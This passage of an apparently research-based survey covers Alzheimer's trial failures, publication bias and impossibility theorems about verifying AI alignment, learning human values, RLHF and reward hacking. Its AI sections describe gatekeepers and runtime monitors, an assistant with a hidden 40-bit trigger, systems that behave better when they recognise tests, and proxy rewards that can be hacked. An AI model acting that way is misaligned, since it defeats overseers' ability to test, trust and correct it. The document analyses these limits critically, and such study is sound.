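Phase 3 trials of Alzheimer's immunotherapies averaged 1,322 participants, enough to detect an effect the size of lecanemab's more than 90% of the time. The early trials could easily have missed a modest benefit, but small size is a poor explanation for the failures in Phase 3. Those failures are good evidence that the drugs tested did not work as well as lecanemab in the people who took them. They are much weaker evidence about drugs that clear more plaque or are given earlier.

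The lecanemab trial arguably ruled out more of the amyloid hypothesis than the failed trials did. The drug removed most of the plaque visible on brain scans, yet patients still declined at nearly three quarters of the usual rate. This is hard to reconcile with the view that plaque drives most of the decline once symptoms have begun. Amyloid may still start the disease years earlier. The makers of lecanemab and donanemab have begun trials in people with plaques but no symptoms. If those trials fail, supporters of the hypothesis can no longer blame a drug that leaves the plaques in place.

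In 2014 the amyloid programme did badly on all four questions. Individual trials had precise results, but researchers had not agreed on what would count as evidence against the amyloid hypothesis. Many supporters did not accept that the failures ruled out anything beyond the drugs tested. Only some of the research effort had moved to other approaches. Of the 54 disease-modifying compounds in trials that February, 25 were small molecules meant to protect nerve cells in other ways, and four targeted tau, another protein that accumulates in the disease. Ten were small molecules aimed at amyloid, and 15 were immunotherapies, mostly antibodies against amyloid. No approach outside amyloid had slowed the disease either.

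Researchers continued to disagree about what the failures of Alzheimer's drugs meant. In 2019, *The "rights" of precision drug development for Alzheimer's disease* put the failure rate of disease-modifying drugs at 100% and called for companies to re-examine how they develop drugs. Two years later, *Nanomedicine-based technologies and novel biomarkers for the diagnosis and treatment* noted growing calls to abandon the amyloid hypothesis and growing interest in combining therapies.

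An observer in 2014 could fairly have called the field stalled. But if everyone had then given up on amyloid, as critics wanted, nobody would have found lecanemab's benefit. The alternatives have not done better since. In November 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug that many hoped would protect the brain, had failed to slow Alzheimer's in two large trials. An observer can use the four questions to identify a stall but, as with Lakatos's criterion, not to show that an approach is hopeless.

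### Counting published failures

A simpler test would be to count how often a field's papers report that a hypothesis failed. *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences* (Fanelli, 2010) did this for 2,434 papers in 20 disciplines. Of these, 84% reported full or partial support for the hypothesis they tested, ranging from 70.2% in space science to 91.5% in psychology and psychiatry. Fanelli had predicted a pattern like this, theorizing that researchers in "harder" sciences have less freedom to find what they expect.

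This ranking only roughly supports the idea that mature sciences report more failures. After adjustment for papers that tested several hypotheses, the odds of a positive result were 2.4 times as high in physics as in space science, close to the 2.7 for general social science. Among applied disciplines, the physical, biological and social sciences did not differ significantly.

The trend over time also makes the share of negative results a doubtful sign of maturity. *Negative results are disappearing from most disciplines and countries* (Fanelli, 2012) examined more than 4,600 papers published between 1990 and 2007. The share with positive results rose from 70% to 86%, according to *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades*, which adds that the absolute number of negative results did not fall. If a high share of negative results marked maturity, science as a whole would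 have become less mature over that period. Fanelli's explanation was that research was becoming less pioneering, researchers were producing and publishing results less objectively, or both.

Publication rules can change the share far more than that. For a *registered report*, a journal decides whether to publish a study by reviewing its plan, before anyone knows the results. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

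Suppose ordinary studies really succeed 44% of the time, and the whole gap arises because failures go unpublished. Of the 56 failures in every 100 studies, journals would then have to publish only about two for the published success rate to reach 96%. Unpublished failures on that scale seem unlikely to be the whole explanation. Researchers can also turn a failure into a success by trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked. The two groups of studies may differ in other ways too, as Scheel cautioned about an earlier version of the comparison in *Positive result rates in psychology*. For instance, registered reports include many attempts to repeat earlier findings, and researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they doubt.

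Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, two found a benefit, one found harm and 22 found neither.

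The researchers in all 25 later trials publicly registered their main outcome before publishing. None of the researchers in the earlier trials did, and some of the earlier papers didn't specify a main outcome. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers could have presented that measure as the main result, about half of the later trials could have looked successful, close to the 57% before 2000.

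Kaplan and Irvin considered several rival explanations for the fall in positive results. Placebo comparisons were about as common in both periods, so the fall is not explained by testing new treatments against stronger alternatives. Nearly all the later trials had some industry support, which should have favoured positive results. Better routine care may have left less room for a new treatment to help. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall. Their data could not show this, because all of the trials after 2000 and none of the earlier ones were registered in advance, so the effect of registration cannot be separated from the effects of other changes around the same time.

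A field that adopts such rules has in one sense matured, because its published record becomes more reliable. But the share of negative results can then jump without researchers knowing any more about the disease. Doctors did learn from one of the later trials, the Women's Health Initiative, that oestrogen plus progestin increased heart disease in older women, and many stopped prescribing it. Kaplan and Irvin cite an economic analysis that estimated a return of about $140 for every dollar spent on the trial.

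Recent counts are also hard to interpret. Neilson and Smith (2026), in *Research integrity and transparency in CAM journals*, repeated a 2001 survey of four journals of complementary and alternative medicine. The 2001 paper had suggested that the journals' bias towards positive results might fade as the young field matured. Articles with positive conclusions rose from 49% in 1995 and 2000 to 81% in 2018 and 2023, and Neilson and Smith infer that the bias has intensified. However, their ratios of positive to negative articles imply that about 3% of articles were negative in both periods. The inconclusive share shrank instead, perhaps partly because commentaries fell from 29% of articles to under 2%. So the bias may not have grown, but there is no sign that it faded.

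In fertility treatment, the share of trials without a significant result rose from 60% (three of five) in 2010–2015 to 75% (nine of twelve) in 2021–2025, according to *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* (2026). With so few trials, the rise could easily be due to chance.

*Balancing the Positives and Negatives* (Vipler, Arnet and colleagues, 2026) used much more data, covering 3,600 randomised trials from five leading general medical journals. It classed 31% of the trials as negative, and that share stayed roughly level from 2014 to 2023. But the share was 22% in the *Lancet* and 51% in both the *BMJ* and *JAMA*. This 29-point gap between general medical journals is wider than the 21-point gap between space science and psychology in Fanelli's first study.

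## Claims that AI alignment cannot be verified

Researchers have already published many impossibility proofs about AI alignment, though the field is young. In one group, the conclusion is that nobody can verify whether an AI system is safe. Most of these proofs start from the halting problem or Rice's theorem, so the mathematics is rarely in doubt. They differ in how precise they are about what they rule out, which is the first of the four questions for telling a maturing field from a stalled one.

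### From halting to harm

Suppose someone has written a perfect harm checker, which takes any program and any input and always correctly reports whether running the program on that input would harm people. Anyone could then use it to solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program T and input I. T only computes and has no contact with the outside world, so running it harms nobody.
2. Write a new program that runs T on I and, if T stops, carries out a harmful action.
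3. Ask the checker about the new program. It does harm exactly when T stops on I, so the answer also settles whether T stops.

Turing proved that no program can settle this for every T and I, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this argument to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any person. They call such a machine containable if a control strategy stops it from acting when doing so would harm people and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would need a perfect harm checker, so they conclude that containment is impossible.

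Much of that conclusion comes from how containment is defined. A strategy that blocks every action it cannot prove harmless would protect people, but it does not count as containment because it also blocks some harmless actions. The theorem rules out only a strategy that blocks every harmful action and no harmless ones.

The step from programs in general to a superintelligence is also weak. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can simulate any other program and that its programming language includes a harmful operation. But a machine could simulate any program it is given while skipping every instruction that would affect the outside world. That machine would meet both assumptions and be harmless on every input. So even though no checker works for all machines of this kind, people may still be able to check a particular one.

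Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, whereas a superintelligence would use an unrestricted programming language and take the state of the world as its input. The seL4 kernel is a partial counterexample because it has been formally verified and is written in C, a general-purpose language, but it is tiny compared with any modern AI system.

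The "busy beaver" problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues use as an illustration, is undecidable in general but can be solved in particular cases. Among the simple machines with n internal states that eventually stop, the busy beaver is the one that leaves the most symbols on its tape. No procedure can identify it for every n. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, it was still unknown whether about 40 of the five-state machines ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration resolved all of these cases with a computer-checked proof.

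### Rice, Gödel and Trakhtenbrot

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026) combines three classical theorems into a broader claim that AGI alignment cannot be verified. Gumbau Mezquita defines AGI as a system that can run any computation and rewrite itself without limit.

Rice's theorem applies to systems that accept unlimited inputs, while Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies to attempts to prove safety in a formal system. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer can list, leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable, so there are safe programs that the system cannot prove safe.

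The third theorem concerns finite hardware. In 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no procedure can list exactly the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. His proof turns a program into a sentence that describes a complete run of it, including the machine's state and memory at each moment. Some finite structure fits the sentence if and only if the program stops. Confirming that no finite structure fits would therefore confirm that the program never stops, and no procedure can do that for every program that runs forever. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can certify safety across all finite machines either.

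Rice's theorem also applies to self-modifying systems. If a rule turns each version of a system into the next, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a safe version will have a safe successor.

Gumbau Mezquita then claims that no sufficiently expressive system can be certified safe by an algorithm, and that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can stay certified. This doesn't follow from the theorems, which show only that no single algorithm works for every system. A particular system may still be certifiable. Suppose a system can rewrite all of its code except a fixed outer layer that blocks a forbidden operation. Its behaviour can keep changing, yet one proof about the outer layer covers all its future versions. Gumbau Mezquita classes such safeguards as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. On that view, a fully general system must be free to remove its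 own safeguards, and few people would want to build one.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues, also from Gödel's and Turing's theorems, that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. But even when some questions about a system are undecidable, others have provable answers, such as whether it can get past a fixed filter.

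### Why violations are easier to confirm than compliance

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, November 2026) presents the most careful version of the argument. In its model, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper has two rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden ones. Every verdict needs a certificate, which is evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For example, a certificate that a program performs a forbidden operation could be the number of steps it takes to reach that operation, which anyone can check by running the program for that many steps.

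Pérez-Acle considers three rules and asks whether certificates can exist for all the violations, or for all the programs that comply.

| Rule | All violations | All compliant programs |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program holds | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Anyone who watches a program for long enough will see it break the first rule if it ever does, but even a million steps without a violation don't show that the next step will be safe. The proof uses the reduction from halting to harm. A rulebook that certified every safe program would certify the program "run T, then perform the forbidden operation" whenever T never stops. We could then run T while searching for that certificate. Eventually either T would stop or we would find the certificate, so we could tell whether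 any program T stops, which no general method can do.

Leaks are harder to confirm than forbidden operations. Suppose a program publishes 0 at once if the secret is 0, but if the secret is 1, it first runs T and publishes 0 only when T stops. If T never stops, the two outputs differ and the program leaks the secret, but nobody can confirm this by watching, because a program that will never publish looks the same as a slow one. Similarly, a program that answers requests only after T stops breaks the third rule exactly when T never stops.

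The safety of a short program can also depend on an unsolved mathematical problem. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches for a counterexample and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. Nobody knows whether this program is safe, although no counterexample exists below 4 × 10¹⁸. The program passed every test of up to a million steps. A similar program, based on the false claim that every square is below one million, failed at step 1,001.

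Pérez-Acle proves a general theorem about rules that cover only a program's visible behavior. Certificates can exist for all the programs in a category defined by such a rule exactly when a finite record of each program's behavior is enough to place it in the category, whatever it does later, and a computer can list the records that suffice. The theorem suggests writing rules that require a visible action, such as "publish a signed statement before acting". Such a rule is easy to certify but often protects less, since a program can publish the statement and then do harm.

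Any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program will also fail to certify some safe program, however long the rulebook is. An example is a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A certificate would make this program unsafe, so none exists. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program is safe but uncertified. It is longer than the certificate checker by a constant. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and each was about 940 characters longer than its checker.

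### What a time limit costs

If programs may run for at most T steps, a gatekeeper can check the first two rules by running the program for T steps, and the third by doing the same for each of a fixed number of requests. This check misses no violations if the computer stops every program at the limit.

A gatekeeper that is always right cannot do much better than this in the worst case. Pérez-Acle describes a program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code and then does the opposite of the verdict. If the verdict is "permitted" and there is enough time left, the program performs the forbidden operation. If the verdict is "forbidden", it does nothing, so an early verdict is wrong either way. The program is short even when T is enormous, because it only has to store the number T.

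In one simulation, Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers against programs written to defeat them, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the gatekeeper that ran the program for the full time was always right. One that watched for half the time was wrong at every limit. With a limit of 1,024 steps, it gave its verdict after 513 steps, and the program broke the rule at step 515.

This result also makes the finite memory of real computers less reassuring. For some programs on a machine with m bits of memory, a gatekeeper that is always right would need roughly 2ᵐ steps.

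### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

Deployed gatekeepers rarely have to admit every safe program. Pérez-Acle therefore separates the programs that a gatekeeper *must* admit from the larger set that it *may* admit. A gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can meet its obligations exactly when there is a set of programs that

- contains every program it must admit,
- contains no forbidden program, and
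- has a membership test that always finishes.

If the gatekeeper may keep some programs waiting forever, the test needs to finish only for members of the set.

The Linux checker for eBPF programs works this way, so it rejects some safe programs. Another method, proof-carrying code, requires each program to come with a proof that the checker can verify. Neither method has to accept a program that computes the checker's verdict on itself and then does the opposite, so such a program can't force a mistake.

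Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that, at best, anyone deciding whether a machine is harmful must accept a small but positive error rate. Pérez-Acle's theorem shows that all the errors can be refusals of safe programs. But the theorem is close to a restatement of its definitions, and it does not show that a useful set exists for any particular AI system. Pérez-Acle leaves that question to future work on real applications.

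Simple rules can reject many safe models. Pérez-Acle tested one that rejects any model containing the forbidden operation, even in a part that never runs. Among all possible models with three internal states, the rule accepted 71.9% of the safe ones, but with five states only 47.3%. A more sophisticated rule could do better on models this small, because an algorithm can classify them exactly.

### Random programs and hostile ones

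Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, to measure how often ordinary programs perform the forbidden operation. Only 1.6% did, most of them within six steps. The next table shows how many of the unsafe 24-instruction programs passed a test that ran them for a fixed time.

| Steps in the test | Unsafe 24-instruction programs that passed |
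|---|---|
| 8 | 30.2% |
| 16 | 2.9% |
| 32 | 0.2% |

Across all lengths, two unsafe programs passed a 64-step test and none passed a test of 128 steps or more. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction mostly affects programs designed to defeat the gatekeeper, rather than typical programs.

Longer tests did not remove one kind of error, in which programs that comply with the secrecy rule fail the test. In tests with at least 64 steps, between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs failed, depending on their length. Pérez-Acle examined the failures at 1,024 and 4,096 steps and found that each occurred because the program published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one output was always longer when the test ended.

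The results for the forbidden operation may be slightly too favourable, because Pérez-Acle left out programs whose behaviour the analysis could not settle, and some of these may perform the operation only after running for a very long time. Programs written by an AI system are also nothing like random strings of instructions. If the system tries to get a harmful program past the gatekeeper, the adversarial case is the relevant one.

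Each of the three rules in Pérez-Acle's paper has a short, exact definition, but none has a procedure that can check every program. The paper does not claim that finite rules are impossible or that deployed AI agents fail, and it gives no probability of harm. The forbidden operation is a specified event, such as opening a safe, rather than a general model of harm. A gatekeeper for a real AI system would first need someone to decide what counts as harm.

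### Systems made to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no method can verify every possible AI system. They propose building systems from parts already proved safe, combined in ways that preserve safety. A finite set of parts can produce infinitely many such systems, none of which would need a universal checker.

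Melo and colleagues' main example is a neural network with a fixed number of layers. Each layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so the network always stops. If its input has L bits, an exhaustive check covers 2ᴸ cases. They call this check decidable but intractable. Even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, which gives about 10²³⁶ possible inputs.

They therefore suggest a filter. A *judge* is a function that takes an input and an output and determines whether the output is acceptable. The system runs the network and passes the input and output to the judge. If the judge rejects the output, the system returns a standard one that the judge is known to accept. Every output the system returns then satisfies the judge, even if nobody understands the network. This avoids Pérez-Acle's lower bound because the filter checks the network's output after it is produced, as a runtime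 monitor does, rather than predicting it.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- *Someone can write the judge.* Melo and colleagues assume a computable function that captures what people want, and acknowledge that defining it is the main difficulty in practice.
- *An acceptable standard output always exists.* A chatbot can usually decline to answer. A car on a motorway has no single action that is safe in every situation.
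- *The judge can assess outputs one at a time.* An agent may take a series of steps that are each harmless but cause harm together.
- *Combining safe parts preserves safety.* In the neural network, a chain of layers stops because each layer does. Melo and colleagues do not show that alignment carries over in the same way, and leave combinations of aligned functions in language models to later work.

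They also admit that loops break the guarantee. A language model stops after a set number of words, but an agent that keeps calling the model may run forever. One remedy is a counter that the agent cannot alter, which ends the run after a fixed number of steps.

Melo and colleagues also propose subtracting a growing penalty for time from the system's reward, so that it eventually prefers to stop. This remedy is much weaker, because it guarantees stopping only if the system pursues the reward its designers specified, and their paper is about the possibility that it does not.

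Gumbau Mezquita objects that a check of one finite system does not cover what that system becomes after modifying itself. This objection is fair against an exhaustive check but weaker against a filter or counter that the system cannot change. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a system that always stops is not necessarily aligned. Their method makes alignment checkable in principle once somebody has defined it.

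### Systems that pass the same tests

Santos-Grueiro made a separate argument in early 2026 that does not depend on the halting problem. Two AI systems can behave alike in every test and still differ in some situation that nobody tested, so test results alone cannot show which system we have.

Suppose one assistant always follows its instructions, and another does so unless its input contains a particular string of 40 binary digits. There are about 1.1 trillion such strings, so a million tests with random strings would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of including the right one. Both assistants may answer instantly and always stop, so the method of Melo and colleagues would not by itself reveal the difference. Unlimited computing power wouldn't reveal it either if only the test results were available.

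Testers face what Pérez-Acle calls "a different limit" because they lack information. In the gatekeeper problem, the gatekeeper knows the rule and can read the code but can't always work out what the code will do. The testers' limit may matter more for present AI systems, because developers rely heavily on tests and cannot fully interpret what a trained network has learned. Melo and colleagues describe the possibility of a large model behaving as intended throughout training and then pursuing a different objective in use.

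Tests still provide evidence about how often a system fails. If a system passes a million tests drawn at random from the situations it will face, we can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about three in a million of those situations. That confidence is not justified if the real situations differ from the tests, or if the system can recognise a test and behave better during it. Developers can also examine the system's internals, which the argument from test results does not cover.

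### Rice's theorem in the news

In October 2026, the news agency RBC-Ukraine reported that fundamental mathematical limits prevent anyone from making AI completely predictable and safe. The Russian version, *8 квадриллионов лет на проверку*, stated in its headline that scientists had proved safe AI impossible. A second outlet published *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* ("The impossibility of creating absolutely safe AI has been proved mathematically").

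Both outlets attributed the finding to a study in the *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society*, without naming its authors or title. The only result about program behaviour they described was Rice's theorem, which Rice published in that journal in 1953. The study was therefore probably his original paper, then 73 years old.

The reports also overextended this theorem, which is about checking every program, to claim that nobody can prove an AI system safe in all situations and that scientists have therefore given up on proofs and use only limited tests. The seL4 proof and the work of Melo and colleagues are inconsistent with that claim.

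The other limit both outlets reported was time. They said that trying every route through 30 cities would take 8.4 quadrillion years, and that this would be a barrier even with unlimited computing power. Unlimited computing power would remove that barrier by definition, and researchers don't need to try every route, as the proof of the shortest Swedish tour showed. The outlets' AI example was six safety settings with ten options each, which makes a million combinations. An ordinary computer can list them in seconds.

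There were similar cases. A month earlier, RBC-Ukraine's *Межа суперінтелекту* had presented the halting problem and Rice's theorem, which it dated to 1951, as a refutation of the technological singularity. In November, OpEdNews' *Sounding the Alarm on AI Alignment* correctly said that a universal safety checker is impossible, but then claimed that Turing's argument "can easily be turned into a proof that alignment is impossible". This does not follow, because a system can be aligned even if there is no general method for checking it.

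Researchers contribute to such misreadings when they leave the conditions out of their titles. The title *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* omits the condition that containment, as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, must also permit every harmless action. Pérez-Acle put the most important condition in the title, claiming only that no finite rulebook can certify *every* safe program.

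## Impossibility theorems about human values, proxy rewards and shutdown

The filter that Melo and colleagues proposed needs a judge that recognises what people want, and nobody has written one. Developers usually try to learn what people want by watching them or by asking them to compare answers. They then train a system to score well on what they have learned, and hope they can switch it off if something goes wrong. Researchers have published impossibility theorems about each of these steps.

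### Telling wants from mistakes

Suppose an assistant watches someone who always picks an apple over a doughnut, and tries to work out what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as two parts. A *reward function* R gives each action in each situation a number that measures how much the person wants it. A *planner* p, which includes all the person's biases and errors, turns a reward function into behaviour. The assistant sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to recover R from it.

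At least three explanations fit the apple:

| Reward for apple | Reward for doughnut | Planner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | Apple |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Apple |
| 0 | 0 | Takes the apple whatever the rewards | Apple |

A person who always chooses apples over doughnuts may like apples and be rational, or prefer doughnuts and be anti-rational, choosing wrongly every time. A rational assistant that accepts the second explanation will give the person a doughnut. The same ambiguity arises for any planner p, which turns a reward function R into behaviour. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel, and the two kinds of person act alike in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the assistant already knows what the person would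 do in every possible situation, so more observation doesn't help. Asking doesn't help either, because what people say is also behaviour.

Every reward function fits every pattern of behaviour, because one can pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and produces that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half of the worst shortfall possible.

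Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function. Reversing both signs adds very little code to the program, so the anti-rational explanation is almost exactly as simple as the rational one.

Simplicity also favours some useless explanations. A planner and a reward function that fit a person's behaviour can together reproduce it, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. One explanation that comes very close to this minimum gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Under this explanation, the person never makes a mistake, and an assistant that maximised the reward would copy all of the person's bad habits.

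A realistic explanation has to include many more details, such as the fact that an irrelevant number can influence how much people will pay for something, and that this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such details make the realistic explanation more complex than the useless ones, but they only conjecture this. Their argument about reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, but it does assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is a single character.

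As a remedy, Armstrong and Mindermann propose "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they err, which cannot come from observation alone. People must share some of these already, because they often agree about who is behaving irrationally. Even a weak assumption can help. Assuming that people choose what they want more often than not rules out the anti-rational explanation, though not the one in which nobody ever errs. The theorem applies only to learning values from behaviour with simplicity as the sole guide, so learning them with some psychology built in may still be possible. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions will be enough.

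### Fitting one reward to many people

Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward function r to the comparisons, and then they train the model to give answers with high rewards. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, assumes that a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability

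e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

If a's reward is higher by 1, this probability is 73%. Developers choose the r that makes the observed comparisons most likely. This makes sense if people are all making noisy guesses about the same truth, but they may also disagree because their values differ.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, treat the problem as a vote. They assume that each answer has a list of numerical features and that its reward is a weighted sum of them, with each voter using different weights. The method has to find one set of weights for everyone. Ge and colleagues ask two things of the resulting ranking:

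- *Pareto optimality.* As in Arrow's theorem, a unanimous preference carries over to the ranking.
- *Pairwise majority consistency.* If the majority preferences form a ranking, and some set of weights produces it, the method must output that ranking.

The usual method fails both. The following example, with 15 voters and six answers, adapts their construction.

| Answer | Features | Reward for 11 voters | Reward for 4 voters | Fitted reward |
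|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 5 | −2 | 1.38 |
| a′ | 1.9, 1 | 4.9 | −1.9 | 1.32 |
| b | 1, 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.73 |
| b′ | 0.9, 1 | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.67 |
| c′ | −0.1, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.06 |
| c | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The larger group gives the two features weights of 1 and 3, and the smaller group gives them −1 and 0. All 15 voters prefer c′ to c, but the fitted reward, with weights of about 0.65 and 0.08, ranks c above c′. Because a beats b, b beats c and a beats c by the same 11 votes to 4, the best fit spaces a, b and c almost evenly, which requires a second weight close to zero. To rank c′ above c, the second weight would have to be more than twice the first. The method fits the other comparisons better by getting this one close comparison wrong. It also fails majority consistency, because weights of 1 and 3 would have given the majority's ranking.

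Ge and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with a broad class of penalties for disagreeing with voters, essentially all those in which each further unit of disagreement adds at least as much to the penalty as the last. The failure on unanimity depends on restricting rewards to weighted sums. Ge and colleagues cite other researchers' result that, if rewards can take any values, the usual method ranks answers the same way as the points system in the section on Arrow's theorem. That system respects unanimity but can still go against the majority.

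Switching to majority preferences isn't enough. Ge and colleagues show that every rule limited to weighted sums that looks only at which of two answers the majority prefers will sometimes violate unanimity. Their solution adds unanimity as a separate constraint:

1. Give each answer a score equal to the number of other answers it beats by majority vote.
2. Consider only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference.
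3. Put the highest-scoring answer that can come first in first place, then the highest-scoring one that can follow it in second place, and so on.

This rule satisfies both requirements and can be computed in polynomial time. Arrow's theorem does not prevent this, since neither requirement is his independence condition. But applying the rule requires knowing the majority preference on each pair of answers and which preferences are unanimous, while in practice each person compares only a few pairs. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating this information from samples. They did not aim to outperform existing methods and report no experiments.

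*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) tests a more practical algorithm on artificial and real preference data. The algorithm violates the two requirements less often than the usual weighted-sum method, but still violates them sometimes.

Another approach is to give up the single ranking. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) links Nash learning from human feedback to *maximal lotteries*, a voting rule from 1984 that may choose at random. In Condorcet's cycle, the rule picks each of the three options with a probability of one third. No single option or other random mixture of options beats this mixture on average.

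Qiu's *Representative Social Choice* (2024) proves impossibility theorems similar to Arrow's in a setting closer to practice, where there are too many people and issues to consult everyone about everything. The decision rule uses only a sample of people's views on particular issues. Qiu also uses learning theory to study how well decisions based on the sample carry over to the whole population.

### Principles that form a cycle

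A single person's values can conflict too. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, takes examples from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved several impossibility theorems in this field. One of them uses four principles, which can be illustrated with four worlds:

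1. World 1 has a thousand people with a very high welfare of 100.
2. World 2 has the same people at 101 and a great many others at 1, whose lives are barely worth living. Improving everyone's life and adding lives worth living does not make a world worse, so world 2 is at least as good as world 1.
3. World 3 has as many people as world 2, all at 2. Given enough people at the bottom, an equal distribution at a slightly higher level than theirs is at least as good as an unequal one, so world 3 is at least as good as world 2.
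4. World 4 has the same number of people, all at 3. Everyone is better off and equality is preserved, so world 4 is better than world 3.

World 4 must therefore be better than world 1. But under the remaining principle, some population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. If world 1 has that population, it must be at least as good as world 4, which is a contradiction. So no complete and consistent ranking of worlds satisfies all four principles.

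An AI system with an ordinary objective function has such a ranking, because the function gives every outcome a number. Eckersley points out that learning the function from people would not avoid the theorem, because the result would still be a complete ranking. Arrow's theorem worried him less, because AI systems may be able to compare how strongly different people feel. But the voters in Ge and colleagues' work only report which answers they prefer, so a system trained on such comparisons lacks that information.

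Eckersley proposes making the objective uncertain instead, for example by letting the system leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. He proves that the system must then leave at least two pairs in such a cycle unranked. If only worlds 1 and 4 were unranked, the other three comparisons would still imply that world 4 is better, so that pair would be ranked after all.

The system could instead assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of breaking each one add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a cycle of n steps, that lower bound is 1/n.

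Uncertainty avoids the contradiction, but the system still has to act. Eckersley lists several things it could do when two options are unranked, such as doing nothing, asking a person or choosing at random, and concedes that none is ideal. If it always took the option with the highest expected value across the possible rankings, it would have a complete ranking again and would certainly break one of the principles. Some philosophers reject one of the principles, most often the last. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into an AI system while people disagree so much about it, which is a political argument that would apply even if the theorem were false.

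He claims in his subtitle that an AGI "should not have a utility function". Beyond the theorems, his main reason is a conjecture that powerful agents that are certain of an open-ended goal will almost always try to disempower others, while uncertain ones will try to disempower only agents that threaten a wide range of objectives. He supports the conjecture with an analogy to totalitarian politics but does not prove it.

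### Almost every proxy can mislead

Whatever method developers use, the reward they end up with is only a proxy for what people want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is completely safe to improve a system's score on a proxy. They define a *policy* as a rule for what to do in each situation, possibly with some randomness, and write J(π) for the average total reward that policy π earns. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

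J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then improves the proxy and makes the true result worse.

One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot has to choose a fixed set of rooms, this pair of reward functions is unhackable, because no set scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the other two.

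Even the better proxy can be hacked if the robot can act randomly. Suppose the robot tosses a coin and cleans the attic only if it lands heads. On average, this scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner. So the coin toss scores higher on the proxy, even though the owner would prefer the clean kitchen.

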